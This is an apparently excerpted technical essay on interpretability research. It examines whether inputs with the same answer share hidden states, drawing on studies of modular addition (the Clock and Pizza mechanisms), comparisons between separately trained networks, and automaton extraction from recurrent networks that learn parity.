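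Galanti and colleagues use this to estimate how many mistakes a network will make on new data. Suppose a network mislabels a share p of a new batch of images. If we label the batch with the network's own answers, a share p of the labels will be wrong, and the network will fit the whole batch perfectly. Fitting more wrong labels generally takes more layers. So if the network's effective depth is less than the minimum needed to fit its training data together with a batch containing a share p of random errors, it probably mislabels less than p of new images. They assume that the mistakes are spread evenly over images and classes, which they accept may not hold in practice.

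Effective depth also depends on the task's difficulty. Parker and colleagues found that networks can learn simple datasets in their shallower layers but need their full depth for harder ones. If same-answer states merge late, then, the network may have memorised its data or may be solving a hard problem. In the hand-built network D, which adds correctly, these states merge only in the logits. An experimenter would need a random-label network trained on the same inputs to know what depth counts as late, and even then the difference would be one of degree.

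### A circle where collapse would give 96 dimensions

How the groups of same-answer states are arranged may be more informative than how tight they are, at least when the answers are related to one another. In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained a two-layer network to add modulo 97. The output weights, one vector per answer, lay on a circle in a plane, as did the embeddings of the input numbers. The evidence is a plot of the main directions of variation and the paper's statement that the output weight matrix has an effective rank of 2, meaning that it varies in only two directions. Under the usual account of neural collapse, the class means and output weights for the 97 answers should form a simplex in 96 dimensions.

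The proposed explanation is a trade-off between separating the answers and keeping the weights small. Neighbouring answers on a crowded circle are hard to tell apart, which raises the training error. But as the number of answers K grows, the extra error approaches a constant, log I<sub>0</sub>(1/τ), which is 0.236 for τ = 1. Here I<sub>0</sub> is a Bessel function and τ controls how sharply the network converts logits into probabilities.

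The saving in weights, by contrast, grows with K. Tan and colleagues represent the penalty by the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in each independent direction. If each answer's weight vector has length 1, the sums are

$$\text{circle: }\sqrt{2K}\approx 13.9,\qquad \text{simplex: }\sqrt{K(K-1)}\approx 96.5\qquad (K=97).$$

The circle has the lower total loss once the penalty coefficient exceeds 0.236/82.6, or about 0.003. This threshold shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K.

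The account also explains why the output weights settle first and the embeddings follow. The error signal that reaches a hidden state is always a weighted sum of the output weight vectors. Once these vectors lie in a plane, training on the task can move the embeddings only within a matching plane, while the weight penalty shrinks any part of them outside it.

None of this shows that a circle indicates an algorithm. Tan and colleagues report no figures for the spread within answer groups and trained no memorising network for comparison. Their calculation of the trade-off depends only on the number of answers and the strength of the penalty, not on addition, so a network that memorised random answers under the same penalty might also save weights by putting its 97 answers on a circle.

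The order of the answers around the circle is stronger evidence. In the network that learned to add, each step around the circle changes the answer by the same amount modulo 97. Only 48 of the 96!/2 possible circular orders have this property, counting mirror images as one. Training on random answers would not favour any of these 48. Neither would storing a table of correct sums, since the table can map each pair to the right answer however the answers are arranged. Someone could still build a table by hand with its answers in this order, so the order is evidence about what training produced, not proof of the mechanism.

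Hidden states for inputs with the same answer can also differ when the answers form a circle. Tan and colleagues approximate the hidden state as the sum of the two embeddings in the plane. For addition modulo 5, the embeddings of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in their theory are at 0, 144, 288, 72 and 216 degrees, and the answer 2 is at 144 degrees. The state for 1 + 1 points at 144 degrees, matching the answer. But the state for 0 + 2 points at 324 degrees, halfway between 0 and 288, which is the opposite direction. A network that gets both sums right must rely on its non-linear step, which this approximation leaves out.

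### Comparing separately trained networks

Another approach is to train the same design several times and compare the resulting networks. If there are many ways to store a set of answers but few ways to compute them, networks that memorise should differ more from run to run.

In Google's *How Can Neural Network Similarity Help Us Understand Training and Generalization?*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio describe testing this on image classifiers in 2018. They trained one group of networks on the true CIFAR-10 labels and another on randomised labels. Within each group, the networks differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training data. They compared pairs of networks using canonical correlation analysis, which looks for a weighted combination of units in each network such that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible across inputs. It then looks for further pairs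 of combinations uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The distance between two networks is low when these correlations are high, regardless of how each network orders its units.

The networks trained on true labels were more alike than those trained on random labels, especially in later layers. In the later hidden layers, two memorising networks differed about as much as a memorising network and a generalising one, even though the two memorising networks had learned the same labels. The distances within each group fell sharply only at the output, where the networks had to make similar predictions.

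In *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, Gu and Tresp (2019) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They trained four networks on the true CIFAR-10 labels and four on random labels. Each set contained two networks of the same design with different starting weights, a deeper version of that design, and a network from another family. All eight fitted their training labels perfectly.

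Gu and Tresp then looked for images that one network, f<sup>1</sup>, assigns most strongly to each class. To keep the images realistic, they searched among the outputs of an image generator trained on the same photographs, starting from 100 random points per class and adjusting each for 1,000 steps. They showed the resulting images x<sup>j</sup> to a second network, f<sup>2</sup>, and computed

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f^1(x^{j})\,\Vert\,f^2(x^{j})\bigr),$$

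where D<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two networks give every class the same probability. The values were very low between networks trained on true labels, even across designs. They were high between networks trained on random labels, including the two that differed only in their starting weights. With partly random labels, the networks grew less alike as the share of random labels increased. Gu and Tresp summarise this as "One way to Learn and N ways to Memorize".

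This measure compares outputs on artificial images, not hidden states. Networks that classify new photographs well tend to agree on realistic new images, whereas nothing in random labels determines how a network should respond to an image outside the training set. The result may therefore reflect little more than the difference in test accuracy. *Memorization in image classification* also found disagreement on new images, which fits this reading. The comparison by Morcos and colleagues is more informative about internal differences because it includes hidden layers.

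Neither half of the slogan holds in general. Gu and Tresp themselves mention two memorising methods that vary little or not at all. Chatterjee's network of lookup tables changes little from run to run, and the nearest-neighbour method, which stores all its training examples and answers with the label of the closest ones, gives the same result every time. Networks that learn can also differ. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained with different learning rates could perform about equally well and still have highly dissimilar hidden states. Zhong and colleagues found that small design changes led networks to learn different algorithms for the same sums. Morrison and colleagues' 100 small networks were not significantly more alike within each kind than between kinds. Variation between runs can hint at memorising if the design and training settings are fixed, but seeing it requires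 several networks, and it cannot show whether a particular one memorises.

A small team in a short research sprint tried to make the comparison on a task with only 32 possible inputs, the sequences of five bits. They trained 20 networks to return the first bit of the sequence and 20 to return a random bit, fixed in advance for each sequence. They treated two states as equal if the average difference per unit was below 0.00001, and scored each pair of layers x and y by

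$$\frac{I(x;y)}{H(x)+H(y)-I(x;y)} .$$

H is the entropy of a layer's states, the number of bits needed to specify which state occurs, and I is the mutual information, the number of bits the two layers share. The similarity of two networks was the average score over all pairs of layers.

The team expected the memorising networks to share more information, and the results in the final layers slightly supported this. The networks that copied the first bit also seemed able to discard more of the input. But the plots were messy, and the team could not tell what they implied about the original idea.

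Part of the trouble was the score, which depends only on which inputs have identical states in each layer. If a layer gives all 32 sequences different states, it holds 5 bits, and any two such layers score 1 whatever the networks are doing. For example, a three-layer network might keep all the sequences apart in the first two layers and merge them into two equal groups in the third. It would score 0.64 against itself and 0.73 against a network that never merges any. The team was dissatisfied with the measure because they had noticed that a network does not score highest against itself.

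The team concluded that they had used a stand-in for the theory to test a stand-in for its prediction. The theory was that two networks work in the same way if a simple change turns one into the other, and the team used information content in its place. The theory predicted that networks that work in similar ways would often pass through similar states. The team replaced this prediction with the assumption that there are more ways to copy the first bit than to memorise pairs of inputs and outputs. They also chose some thresholds arbitrarily, such as how low the error had to be to count as zero. Two members wrote afterwards that they should have worked out what each possible result would mean before running the experiment.

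## Why can a working algorithm hold different states for the same answer?

In Tan and colleagues' approximate account of addition modulo 5, the states for 1 + 1 and 0 + 2 point in opposite directions, although both sums are 2. A network can still answer both correctly. Researchers have worked out almost completely how some small networks do modular addition, and they describe two procedures, the Clock and the Pizza. Both start by placing the numbers on a circle, but only the Clock then maps all pairs with the same answer to the same point.

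### The Clock: adding angles

The numbers from 0 to p − 1 can be placed on a circle, with the number t at the angle wt, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1 the numbers sit in order, as on a clock face, and with a larger k each number sits k places past the previous one. Nanda and colleagues concluded that their network, which adds modulo 113, works in three steps.

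First, the embedding turns a into the pair (cos wa, sin wa) and b into (cos wb, sin wb). Second, the attention layer and the neurons after it multiply these numbers and combine the products:

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb$$

$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin wa\,\cos wb+\cos wa\,\sin wb$$

Third, the output weights give each candidate answer c the score

$$\cos(w(a+b-c))=\cos(w(a+b))\cos wc+\sin(w(a+b))\sin wc .$$

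The score is 1 for the correct answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns, and every other candidate scores lower. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, the number 10 sits at 300 degrees and 3 at 90. These add up to 390 degrees, the same as 30, which is where 1 sits. The answer 1 therefore gets a score of 1, while 0 and 2 each get 0.87.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer's two neighbours would score 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores. The right answer has different neighbours on each circle, so no other answer scores highly on all five.

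Inputs with the same answer should produce matching internal states at the second step, because that step's results depend only on a + b. The pairs (10, 3) and (9, 4) would produce identical numbers there.

Nanda and colleagues supported this account by analyzing the trained network. Only six frequencies had noticeable strength in its embeddings, and later layers used five of them. The weights that convert the activations of 512 neurons into logits use almost exclusively ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the activations. Removing the ten directions raised the error to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Removing everything except the ten directions halved the original error. *Understanding AI from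 the Inside* (2026), a review of research that reverse-engineers networks, still describes the learned algorithm as using trigonometric identities to do modular addition.

Same-answer states agree only along those ten directions. The neurons' activations also contained terms that vary among pairs with the same answer. When Nanda and colleagues deleted these terms, leaving only the parts that depend on a + b, the error fell by 77%. Comparing all 512 activations would therefore show less agreement than comparing only along the directions that the output weights use.

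Even along those directions, the match is only approximate. For k = 52, the activations followed 60.5 cos wa cos wb − 65.5 sin wa sin wb. This would reduce to a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) if the two coefficients were equal. Because they differ, a small term in cos(w(a − b)) remains, about 4% as large as the cos(w(a + b)) term.

### The Pizza: averaging points

The Clock has to multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b. Attention can do this because it scales what one position passes on by a weight that depends on the inputs. Zhong and colleagues fixed all the attention weights at the same value in some of their networks, so the attention layer could only add the two embeddings. Networks of this kind still learned to add perfectly modulo 59.

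Their procedure starts from the same circle and then takes the midpoint of the two points. Writing E<sub>a</sub> and E<sub>b</sub> for the embeddings,

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2}=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The expression in brackets gives a direction that depends on a + b. The factor in front depends on a − b. Its absolute value is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and a negative value puts the midpoint on the opposite side. The midpoints for all pairs with the same answer therefore lie on one straight line through the centre. The p answers give p lines, which divide the disc into slices like a pizza's, and the network has to identify which line the midpoint is on.

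On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, pairs of numbers that give the answer 4 can have different midpoints. The midpoint of (2, 2) is on the rim at 60 degrees. The midpoints of (1, 3) and (0, 4) are also at 60 degrees, but they are 0.87 and 0.5 from the centre. The pairs (11, 5) and (10, 6) both sum to 16, which is also 4 on the clock. Since 11 and 5 are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of (10, 6) is 0.5 from the centre in the opposite direction, at 240 degrees.

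| Pair | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre | State after folding (α, β) | Score for answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 60° | 1.00 | (−0.37, 0.71) | 0.80 |
| (1, 3) | 60° | 0.87 | (−0.32, 0.61) | 0.69 |
| (0, 4) | 60° | 0.50 | (−0.18, 0.35) | 0.40 |
| (11, 5) | none | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (10, 6) | 240° | 0.50 | (−0.18, 0.35) | 0.40 |

Before folding, the midpoints for the answer 4 stretch across the disc. The pairs (2, 2) and (8, 8) both give 4, but their midpoints are 2 apart, the maximum possible distance. The midpoint of (2, 2) is only 0.26 from that of (2, 3), which gives 5. The pair (11, 5) also gives 4, and its midpoint is at the centre, the same point as for (0, 6) and (1, 7), which give 6 and 8.

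Over all 144 pairs, the average squared distance is 1.09 between midpoints with the same answer and exactly 1 between midpoints with different answers. NC1, the variance ratio used in research on neural collapse, is undefined here because the mean of every answer's midpoints is the centre, which makes the ratio's denominator zero. No part of the procedure is specific to any one pair, but anyone who expected an algorithm to bring same-answer states together would wrongly conclude that this layer belongs to a lookup table.

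### How the next layer folds the line

The next layer has to treat the two halves of each line alike. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy for a network to build: add one neuron that keeps only the positive part of x to another that keeps only the positive part of −x. For a midpoint (x, y), Zhong and colleagues give the example

$$\alpha=|x|-|y|,\qquad \beta=\frac{|x+y|-|x-y|}{\sqrt2}.$$

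Opposite points give the same α and β, so each line folds at the centre into a single ray. The step also roughly doubles the angle, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every t. The line for the answer 4, at 60 degrees, becomes a ray at 117 degrees, close to the number 4's own angle of 120 degrees. The output weights then give each candidate c the score α cos wc + β sin wc. For (2, 2), the answer 4 scores 0.80, ahead of 0.71 for 3 and 0.67 for 5.

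Trained networks use a messier version with more terms. Zhong and colleagues traced one network weight by weight and found that 44 neurons corresponded to the first circle. The weighted sum of those neurons closely followed 8 cos(2t + 2), which is cos 2t with a different amplitude and phase.

Folding doesn't remove the distance from the centre. If a midpoint is half as far out, then x and y are half as large, and so are α, β and every score. The Pizza's logits are therefore approximately

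$$Q_{abc}\approx\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

whereas the Clock's have only the second factor. Removing the first factor would take a division, and the network can do without one, because scaling all the scores by the same positive amount leaves the same answer on top. Nor is the factor a quirk of this particular fold. Zhong and colleagues prove that any weighted sum of the sines and cosines of the two angles contains cos(w(a − b)/2) if it treats the two numbers alike.

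The comparison now depends heavily on the similarity measure. After folding, all the states for the answer 4 point the same way, so their cosine similarity is 1, except for the state at the centre, which has no direction. The straight-line distance between (2, 2) and (11, 5) is still 0.80. Before folding, even cosine similarity fails to group states with the same answer, since it is −1 for (2, 2) and (8, 8).

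The pair (11, 5) scores zero for every answer, so a single circle can't handle it. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. One circle of the constant-attention network alone gave the right answer for 32.8% of pairs. Several circles together do better, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

The same network had also formed companion circles with doubled angles. On the 12-hour clock, 11 and 5 are opposite each other, but doubling their angles puts both at 300 degrees. A companion circle adds −cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)) to the scores, and for (11, 5) this term is highest at the answer 4. These circles contributed little by the end of training, since the network still scored 99.7% without them.

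Zhong and colleagues tested whether the network used the Pizza algorithm by isolating its three main circles and comparing the resulting logits with the Pizza and Clock formulas. For each circle, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%.

### Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance

To sort networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two measures. Gradient symmetricity compares the effect on a logit of small changes to each of the two embeddings:

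$$s_g=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S}\operatorname{sim}\!\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\ \frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right)$$

S is a random sample of 100 triples, each with two inputs and a candidate answer, and sim is cosine similarity. The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so a small change to either embedding has the same effect, and s<sub>g</sub> is 1. For the Clock, differentiating the logit formula gives one gradient at the angle w(c − b) and the other at w(c − a). Their cosine similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs.

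Distance irrelevance looks only at the logit of the correct answer. Let L<sub>i,j</sub> be that logit for the pair (i, j). Then

$$q=\frac{\frac1p\sum_{d}\operatorname{std}_i\,(L_{i,\,i+d})}{\operatorname{std}_{i,j}\,(L_{i,j})}.$$

The numerator of q is the standard deviation of the correct logit among pairs whose numbers differ by the same amount d, averaged over all d. The denominator is its standard deviation over all pairs. If the difference between the numbers determines the correct logit, as in an ideal Pizza, q is 0.

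| | Ideal Pizza | Constant-attention network | Ideal Clock | Ordinary-attention network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 100% | 99.37% | 0% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0 | 0.17 | undefined | 0.85 |

Distance irrelevance is undefined for an ideal Clock because all its correct logits are equal, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The value of 0.85 therefore reflects the imperfections of a real network. After Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the ordinary-attention network, its correct logits varied with a + b but not with a − b. They conjecture that pairs with the same answer reach almost the same point after the second step, and that the output weights then produce higher correct logits for some answers than for others.

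Distance irrelevance also compares pairs within groups, but it groups them by their difference instead of their answer. Replacing differences with sums in the formula would give a same-answer test on the correct logit. For an ideal Pizza with an odd p, the result would be exactly 1, the value expected if sharing an answer had no effect on the logit. For the isolated circles of the ordinary-attention network, it would be near 0. Grouping by difference reveals the regularity in the Pizza's logits, but one has to know or guess the network's procedure before thinking to group that way.

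When the measures conflict, Zhong and colleagues use low distance irrelevance to identify a Pizza and high gradient symmetricity to rule out a Clock. They also trained networks with attention at different points between constant and ordinary. Networks with attention closer to ordinary learned the Clock instead of the Pizza, and wider networks did so only when attention was closer still to ordinary. Ordinary attention allows a Clock but doesn't guarantee one. One wide transformer with ordinary attention was a Pizza by both measures, with a gradient symmetricity of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156.

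### One algorithm or two?

Two 2025 papers that share several authors dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

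The theorem needs a modulus with suitable factors, but 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues instead group numbers that are close together on one of the network's circles, rather than numbers with the same remainder. At frequency 17, for example, numbers that are 7 apart are neighbours, because 17 × 7 is 119, or 1 modulo 59. A neuron at that frequency that responds most strongly to 0 responds next most strongly to 7 and 52, then to 14 and 45. Its activation narrows the answer to a group of neighbours. Neurons at other frequencies pick out other groups, and the right answer is the number that belongs to all of them.

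They also estimate how many frequencies this takes. Suppose a network uses m frequencies chosen at random, each adding at most 1 to an answer's score. If m is greater than the natural logarithm of the modulus, the right answer's score exceeds every other answer's by more than 0.156m at least half the time. The network of Nanda and colleagues used five frequencies for a modulus of 113, whose natural logarithm is about 4.7. The estimate is not guaranteed to hold, because its derivation uses approximations that are poor for some candidate answers. In trained networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

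In their main measurement, McCracken and colleagues fitted the input to each first-layer neuron, before its non-linear step, with a sum of two waves of the same frequency, one in a and one in b. The fit was close for networks without attention and for transformers with constant or ordinary attention. Over a wide range of training settings, they could replace the neurons with the fitted waves and keep perfect accuracy.

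Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had circular embeddings, and the rest showed lines or looping curves. According to McCracken and colleagues, those shapes appear when someone plots a direction from one frequency against a direction from another.

The two measures are still meaningful. McCracken and colleagues use "algorithm" for the strategy of the whole network, and they accept that very different Pizza and Clock circuits can implement it. They compare this to breadth-first search, a method of exploring connected points that a programmer can implement with either a linked list or a queue. The strategy is also defined very broadly. They note in their proof that every neuron with a wave-like response satisfies the definition, so finding the strategy in both kinds of network adds little to finding waves in both. A test that compares hidden states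 depends on the circuit, and the procedures can still differ at that level.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and claim that the Clock does not occur naturally. They start from the same two-wave neurons, whose input is

$$\cos(wa+\varphi^{L})+\cos(wb+\varphi^{R}),$$

where the phases φ<sup>L</sup> and φ<sup>R</sup> set where each wave peaks. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the inputs to all neurons of one frequency depend only on the midpoint's two coordinates, and together they form the Pizza's disc. If the phases are independent, the inputs depend on all four sines and cosines, and they form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case gives the Clock's circle at this layer.

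To see which case occurs, they trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which pair of numbers, a and b, activates each neuron most. A neuron with equal phases peaks at a = b. In both transformer designs, most neurons peaked near a = b, and the distributions of peaks were similar. The maximum mean discrepancy between them, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.03. It was 0.17 between ordinary-attention transformers and networks without attention that receive the two embeddings side by side.

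Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also analyzed the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. For its neurons of one frequency, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in their inputs, and the points filled a disc. They also counted holes across many networks to distinguish discs, which have none, from circles, which have one. The results were similar, with the transformers mostly having discs in the first layer and discs or circles in later layers.

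They object that neither measure always separates constant from ordinary attention. They computed gradient symmetricity over all of the roughly 205,000 triples instead of a sample of 100, and the values for the two designs still overlapped. They conclude that the measures only detect whether the two phases in each neuron differ.

But the measures are meant to distinguish procedures, and Zhong and colleagues had already found the Pizza algorithm in a transformer with ordinary attention, so we should expect some overlap between the designs. The reported numbers are also evidence against the conclusion that the two designs are very close under all metrics. The discrepancy is 0.21 for distance irrelevance but 0.775 for gradient symmetricity, which the paper itself calls a very strong difference.

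A disc in the first layer is also compatible with low gradient symmetricity. The disc shows where the states lie for the 3,481 actual inputs, whereas gradients measure the effect of a slight change to an embedding, which would also change ordinary attention weights. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some first-layer neurons in ordinary-attention networks respond directly to a + b, which they attribute to attention acting as a weak non-linear step.

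The older results from the modulo-113 network support the same conclusion. In a pure Pizza, the extra factor that depends on a − b would have left cos(w(a + b)) explaining only 8/π², or 81%, of the variance along each direction that the output weights read. Nanda and colleagues found 93% to 98%. The states that the output weights read were therefore closer to a Clock than to a Pizza, though the states entering the neurons may have had a different shape.

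The most plausible reading is that the ideal Clock describes the later part of the computation better than the earlier part. This worsens the problem for same-answer comparisons, because if even networks classed as Clocks pass through a disc, their states for the same answer are also spread along a line.

### Information that the answer does not need

The networks that receive the embeddings side by side keep even more information about the inputs. A point on their torus gives both a and b exactly, as in the hand-built network D. The Pizza's midpoint is the same for (1, 3) and (3, 1), but it still shows how far apart the numbers are. The Clock's second step keeps only the sum. An algorithm can therefore carry information that the answer doesn't need, as long as later steps ignore it or, like the Pizza's distance factor, it doesn't change which answer scores highest.

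A linear probe, another common way to look for an answer inside a network, is a classifier that scores each answer by a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. It also fails on the Pizza's midpoints. Suppose a probe got every pair right. Averaged over the pairs whose answer is 4, the score for 4 would exceed the score for 5. But the average midpoint of those pairs is the centre, where each score is just its constant, so the constant for 4 would have to be larger than the constant for 5. The pairs whose answer is 5 would require the reverse. So no linear probe can get all the pairs right, even though the midpoint determines the answer for all but the opposite pairs. Adding more circles of the same kind doesn't help, because the average is at the centre of each one.

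An experimenter who already suspected that a network used the Pizza algorithm could double the angle of every midpoint and ignore its distance from the centre. States with the same answer would then coincide, except those at the centre. But transforming states before comparing them can mislead, because a flexible enough transformation can make any same-answer states coincide, including those of a lookup table. The second layer of the hand-built network C does this to nine stored entries. Doubling the angle is informative about the Pizza because it is a simple rule that applies to every pair, and because the network's next layer performs nearly the same operation.

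## When should two input sequences lead a recurrent network to the same state?

The networks that add modulo 59 or 113 produce one answer for each complete input. A recurrent network can produce an answer after every symbol, so its hidden state has to support all the later answers as well as the present one. Two sequences with the same correct answer now can therefore need different hidden states.

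Suppose a network reads zeros and ones, and should output 1 whenever the number of ones so far is a multiple of 3 and 0 otherwise. After "1" the correct output is 0, and after "11" it is also 0. If another 1 arrives, the count becomes 2 in the first case and 3 in the second, so the correct outputs are 0 and 1. A network with the same hidden state after "1" and "11" would give the same output in both cases, because it applies the same weights to the same state and the same symbol, so one of the outputs would be wrong. A test that expects hidden states to match whenever the current outputs match would therefore penalize a network that counts correctly.

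### Distinguishing continuations

A distinguishing continuation is a string that, when appended to two sequences, makes their correct outputs differ. The string "1" is a distinguishing continuation for "1" and "11". The sequences "1" and "1111" have none, because their counts of ones both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, and any continuation adds the same number of ones to each. Two sequences may share a state exactly when they have no distinguishing continuation.

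To put this formally, let L be the set of sequences whose correct output is 1. Two sequences u and v are equivalent if

$$\text{for every string } w:\qquad uw\in L \iff vw\in L .$$

The string w can be empty, so equivalent sequences also have the same present answer. A deterministic finite automaton is a machine with a finite list of states, an output for each state, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and symbol. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, such a machine can solve the task if and only if the relation sorts all possible sequences into finitely many classes. The smallest automaton that works has one state for each class, as the theorem is stated in *Banach Spaces Generated by Finite-Valued Functions* (2026). Counting modulo 3 needs three states. Checking whether brackets balance needs infinitely many, because each depth of nesting takes a different number of closing brackets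 to finish.

*Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the point that once two sequences reach the same state, neither their wording nor the route to that state matters for the rest of the computation. The theorem requires a network to give two sequences different states if some continuation distinguishes them, but it doesn't require the network to give equivalent sequences the same state. A network could always keep "1" and "1111" in separate states without making mistakes, provided it responded to both in the same way.

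### Reading an automaton off the hidden states

To compare a recurrent network with this ideal, researchers extract an automaton from it. They run the network on many sequences and treat the hidden state after each sequence as a state of the automaton, counting hidden states within some small distance of each other as one. They then feed in one more symbol to find where each state leads, and read the state's output from the network's output layer.

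If no two hidden states coincide, the automaton is a tree that branches at every symbol and has a separate state for each sequence. It is effectively a lookup table, and for sequences of zeros and ones up to length 10 it has 2,047 states, including the starting state. If enough hidden states coincide, every symbol eventually leads to an existing state, which determines the automaton's behaviour for sequences of any length.

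The extracted automaton may have more states than the task needs, so a second step removes the extra ones. Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard method from 1971, begins by grouping all states with the same output. It then splits a group whenever the same symbol takes some members to one group and some to another. In the counting example, the states for "1" and "11" start in the same group. Reading a 1 takes "11" to a state with output 1 and "1" to a state with output 0, so the algorithm separates them. It never separates "1" from "1111", so those two become a single state.

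This second step leaves every output unchanged, so it cannot turn a table into an algorithm. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, note that their own method starts from a tree of sample strings, and that minimising this tree alone would not let it handle any string outside the sample. They therefore first merge two states if their outputs agree and the cosine similarity of the network's hidden states exceeds 1 − κ, where κ is a small tolerance. The first condition is only the present-answer criterion, which "1" and "11" meet in the counting example, so they stay separate only if their hidden states are far enough apart.

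The method recovered automata that matched the networks on all seven Tomita languages, a standard benchmark of string sets such as "all strings without three a's in a row". When Merrill and Tsilivis kept training a network after it reached perfect accuracy, its hidden states became more compressed, which made extraction easier. Among other methods, clustering the hidden states requires choosing the number of states beforehand, and a query-based method needs some way to check a proposed automaton against the true one.

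### A network that learns parity

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) is the most detailed study of how such an automaton forms during training. Its main task was parity, where the network outputs 0 if it has read an even number of ones and 1 if it has read an odd number. An automaton needs only two states to do this. The network had one recurrent layer of 100 ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero. Van Rossem and Saxe trained it for 1,000 passes on all sequences up to length 10, with small starting weights and no penalty on large weights, and extracted an automaton after each pass.

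At first the automaton had few states, with random outputs. It then grew into a complete tree that fitted the training data, with one state per sequence. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once every transition led to an existing state, the error on longer sequences fell suddenly at all lengths at once. The network was still correct on sequences of length 10,000, a thousand times longer than any in training. Its final automaton had far more than two states, but Hopcroft's algorithm reduced it to the two-state automaton for parity.

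The average distance between the hidden states never decreased during training, so the states shrinking towards each other can't fully explain why distances fell below a fixed threshold.

In all 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged, the two sequences agreed on all future outputs. This is limited evidence, because a network that fits its training data can't merge sequences whose outputs differ. Parity also can't show whether merging requires agreement on all future outputs or only on the current one, because sequences with the same parity now will have the same parity after any continuation. Van Rossem and Saxe repeated their experiments on randomly generated tasks with up to seven states, which provide a better test. A task that needs three or more states but has only two outputs must contain sequences that agree now and differ later. The results were qualitatively similar.

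For anyone using such comparisons as a test, the pairs that did not merge matter more. About 1.05 million pairs of training sequences have the same parity, so if the count of merged pairs comes from a single network, only one in ten of these pairs merged. Pairs merged only if both sequences exceeded a certain length, and many pairs of longer sequences did not merge either, perhaps because their hidden states never came close during training. A test that compared only short sequences would therefore have found no matching states, even in a network that computes parity perfectly.

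### The conditions for a merger

The training objective doesn't reward a network for merging states. Van Rossem and Saxe propose that merging arises from continuity, meaning that nearby hidden states produce similar outputs. Suppose two sequences should have the same outputs and the network already gets one of them right. Moving the other sequence's hidden state towards that of the first also moves its outputs towards the correct ones, so training can reduce the error by bringing the two states together.

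They turn this into a model of two nearby hidden states that training can move freely. Each state is followed by the same N continuations from the training data, and the outputs are approximately linear functions of the state. Let dh be the difference between the two states and dy<sub>i</sub> the difference between the network's outputs after continuation i. The squared distance at the end of training is then

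$$\lVert dh\rVert^2=\frac{A}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{A^2}{4}+B^2},$$

$$A=\lVert dh(0)\rVert^2-\frac{N\tau_y}{\tau_h}\,\frac{\langle\lVert dy_i(0)\rVert^2\rangle}{\lVert dh(0)\rVert^2},\qquad B^2=\frac{N\tau_y}{\tau_h}\,\bigl\langle\lVert y^*_{2,i}-y^*_{1,i}\rVert^2\bigr\rangle .$$

Here (0) marks the start of training, y* is a correct output, and angle brackets denote an average over continuations. The constants τ<sub>h</sub> and τ<sub>y</sub> set how slowly the states and the outputs change. B is zero only if the correct outputs agree after every continuation in the training data, which is the Myhill–Nerode criterion restricted to those data. The distance vanishes only if B is zero and A is negative or zero.

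For a network with small random starting weights, the two requirements become

$$y^*_{1,i}=y^*_{2,i}\ \text{ for all } i\qquad\text{and}\qquad C<N\,G^{\,n-m}.$$

G is the average factor by which one step of the untrained network multiplies the distance between two states. It is below 1, and smaller starting weights make it smaller. m is the length of the shorter sequence, n is the length of the shortest continuation (zero in this experiment), and C is an unknown constant. Sequences are more likely to merge with more data, smaller starting weights and longer sequences. If C/N were 1,000, sequences would need at least 4 symbols to merge when G is 0.1 and at least 10 when G is 0.5.

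Varying the amount of data and the starting weights produced the sharp boundary that the condition predicts. Every network fitted its training data. Networks on one side of the boundary kept the tree and scored 50% on sequences of length 100, which is chance. On the other side, the number of states collapsed and the score jumped to 100%. Counting states therefore distinguished tables from algorithms among networks with the same design and the same perfect training score, but the score on long sequences did so just as well.

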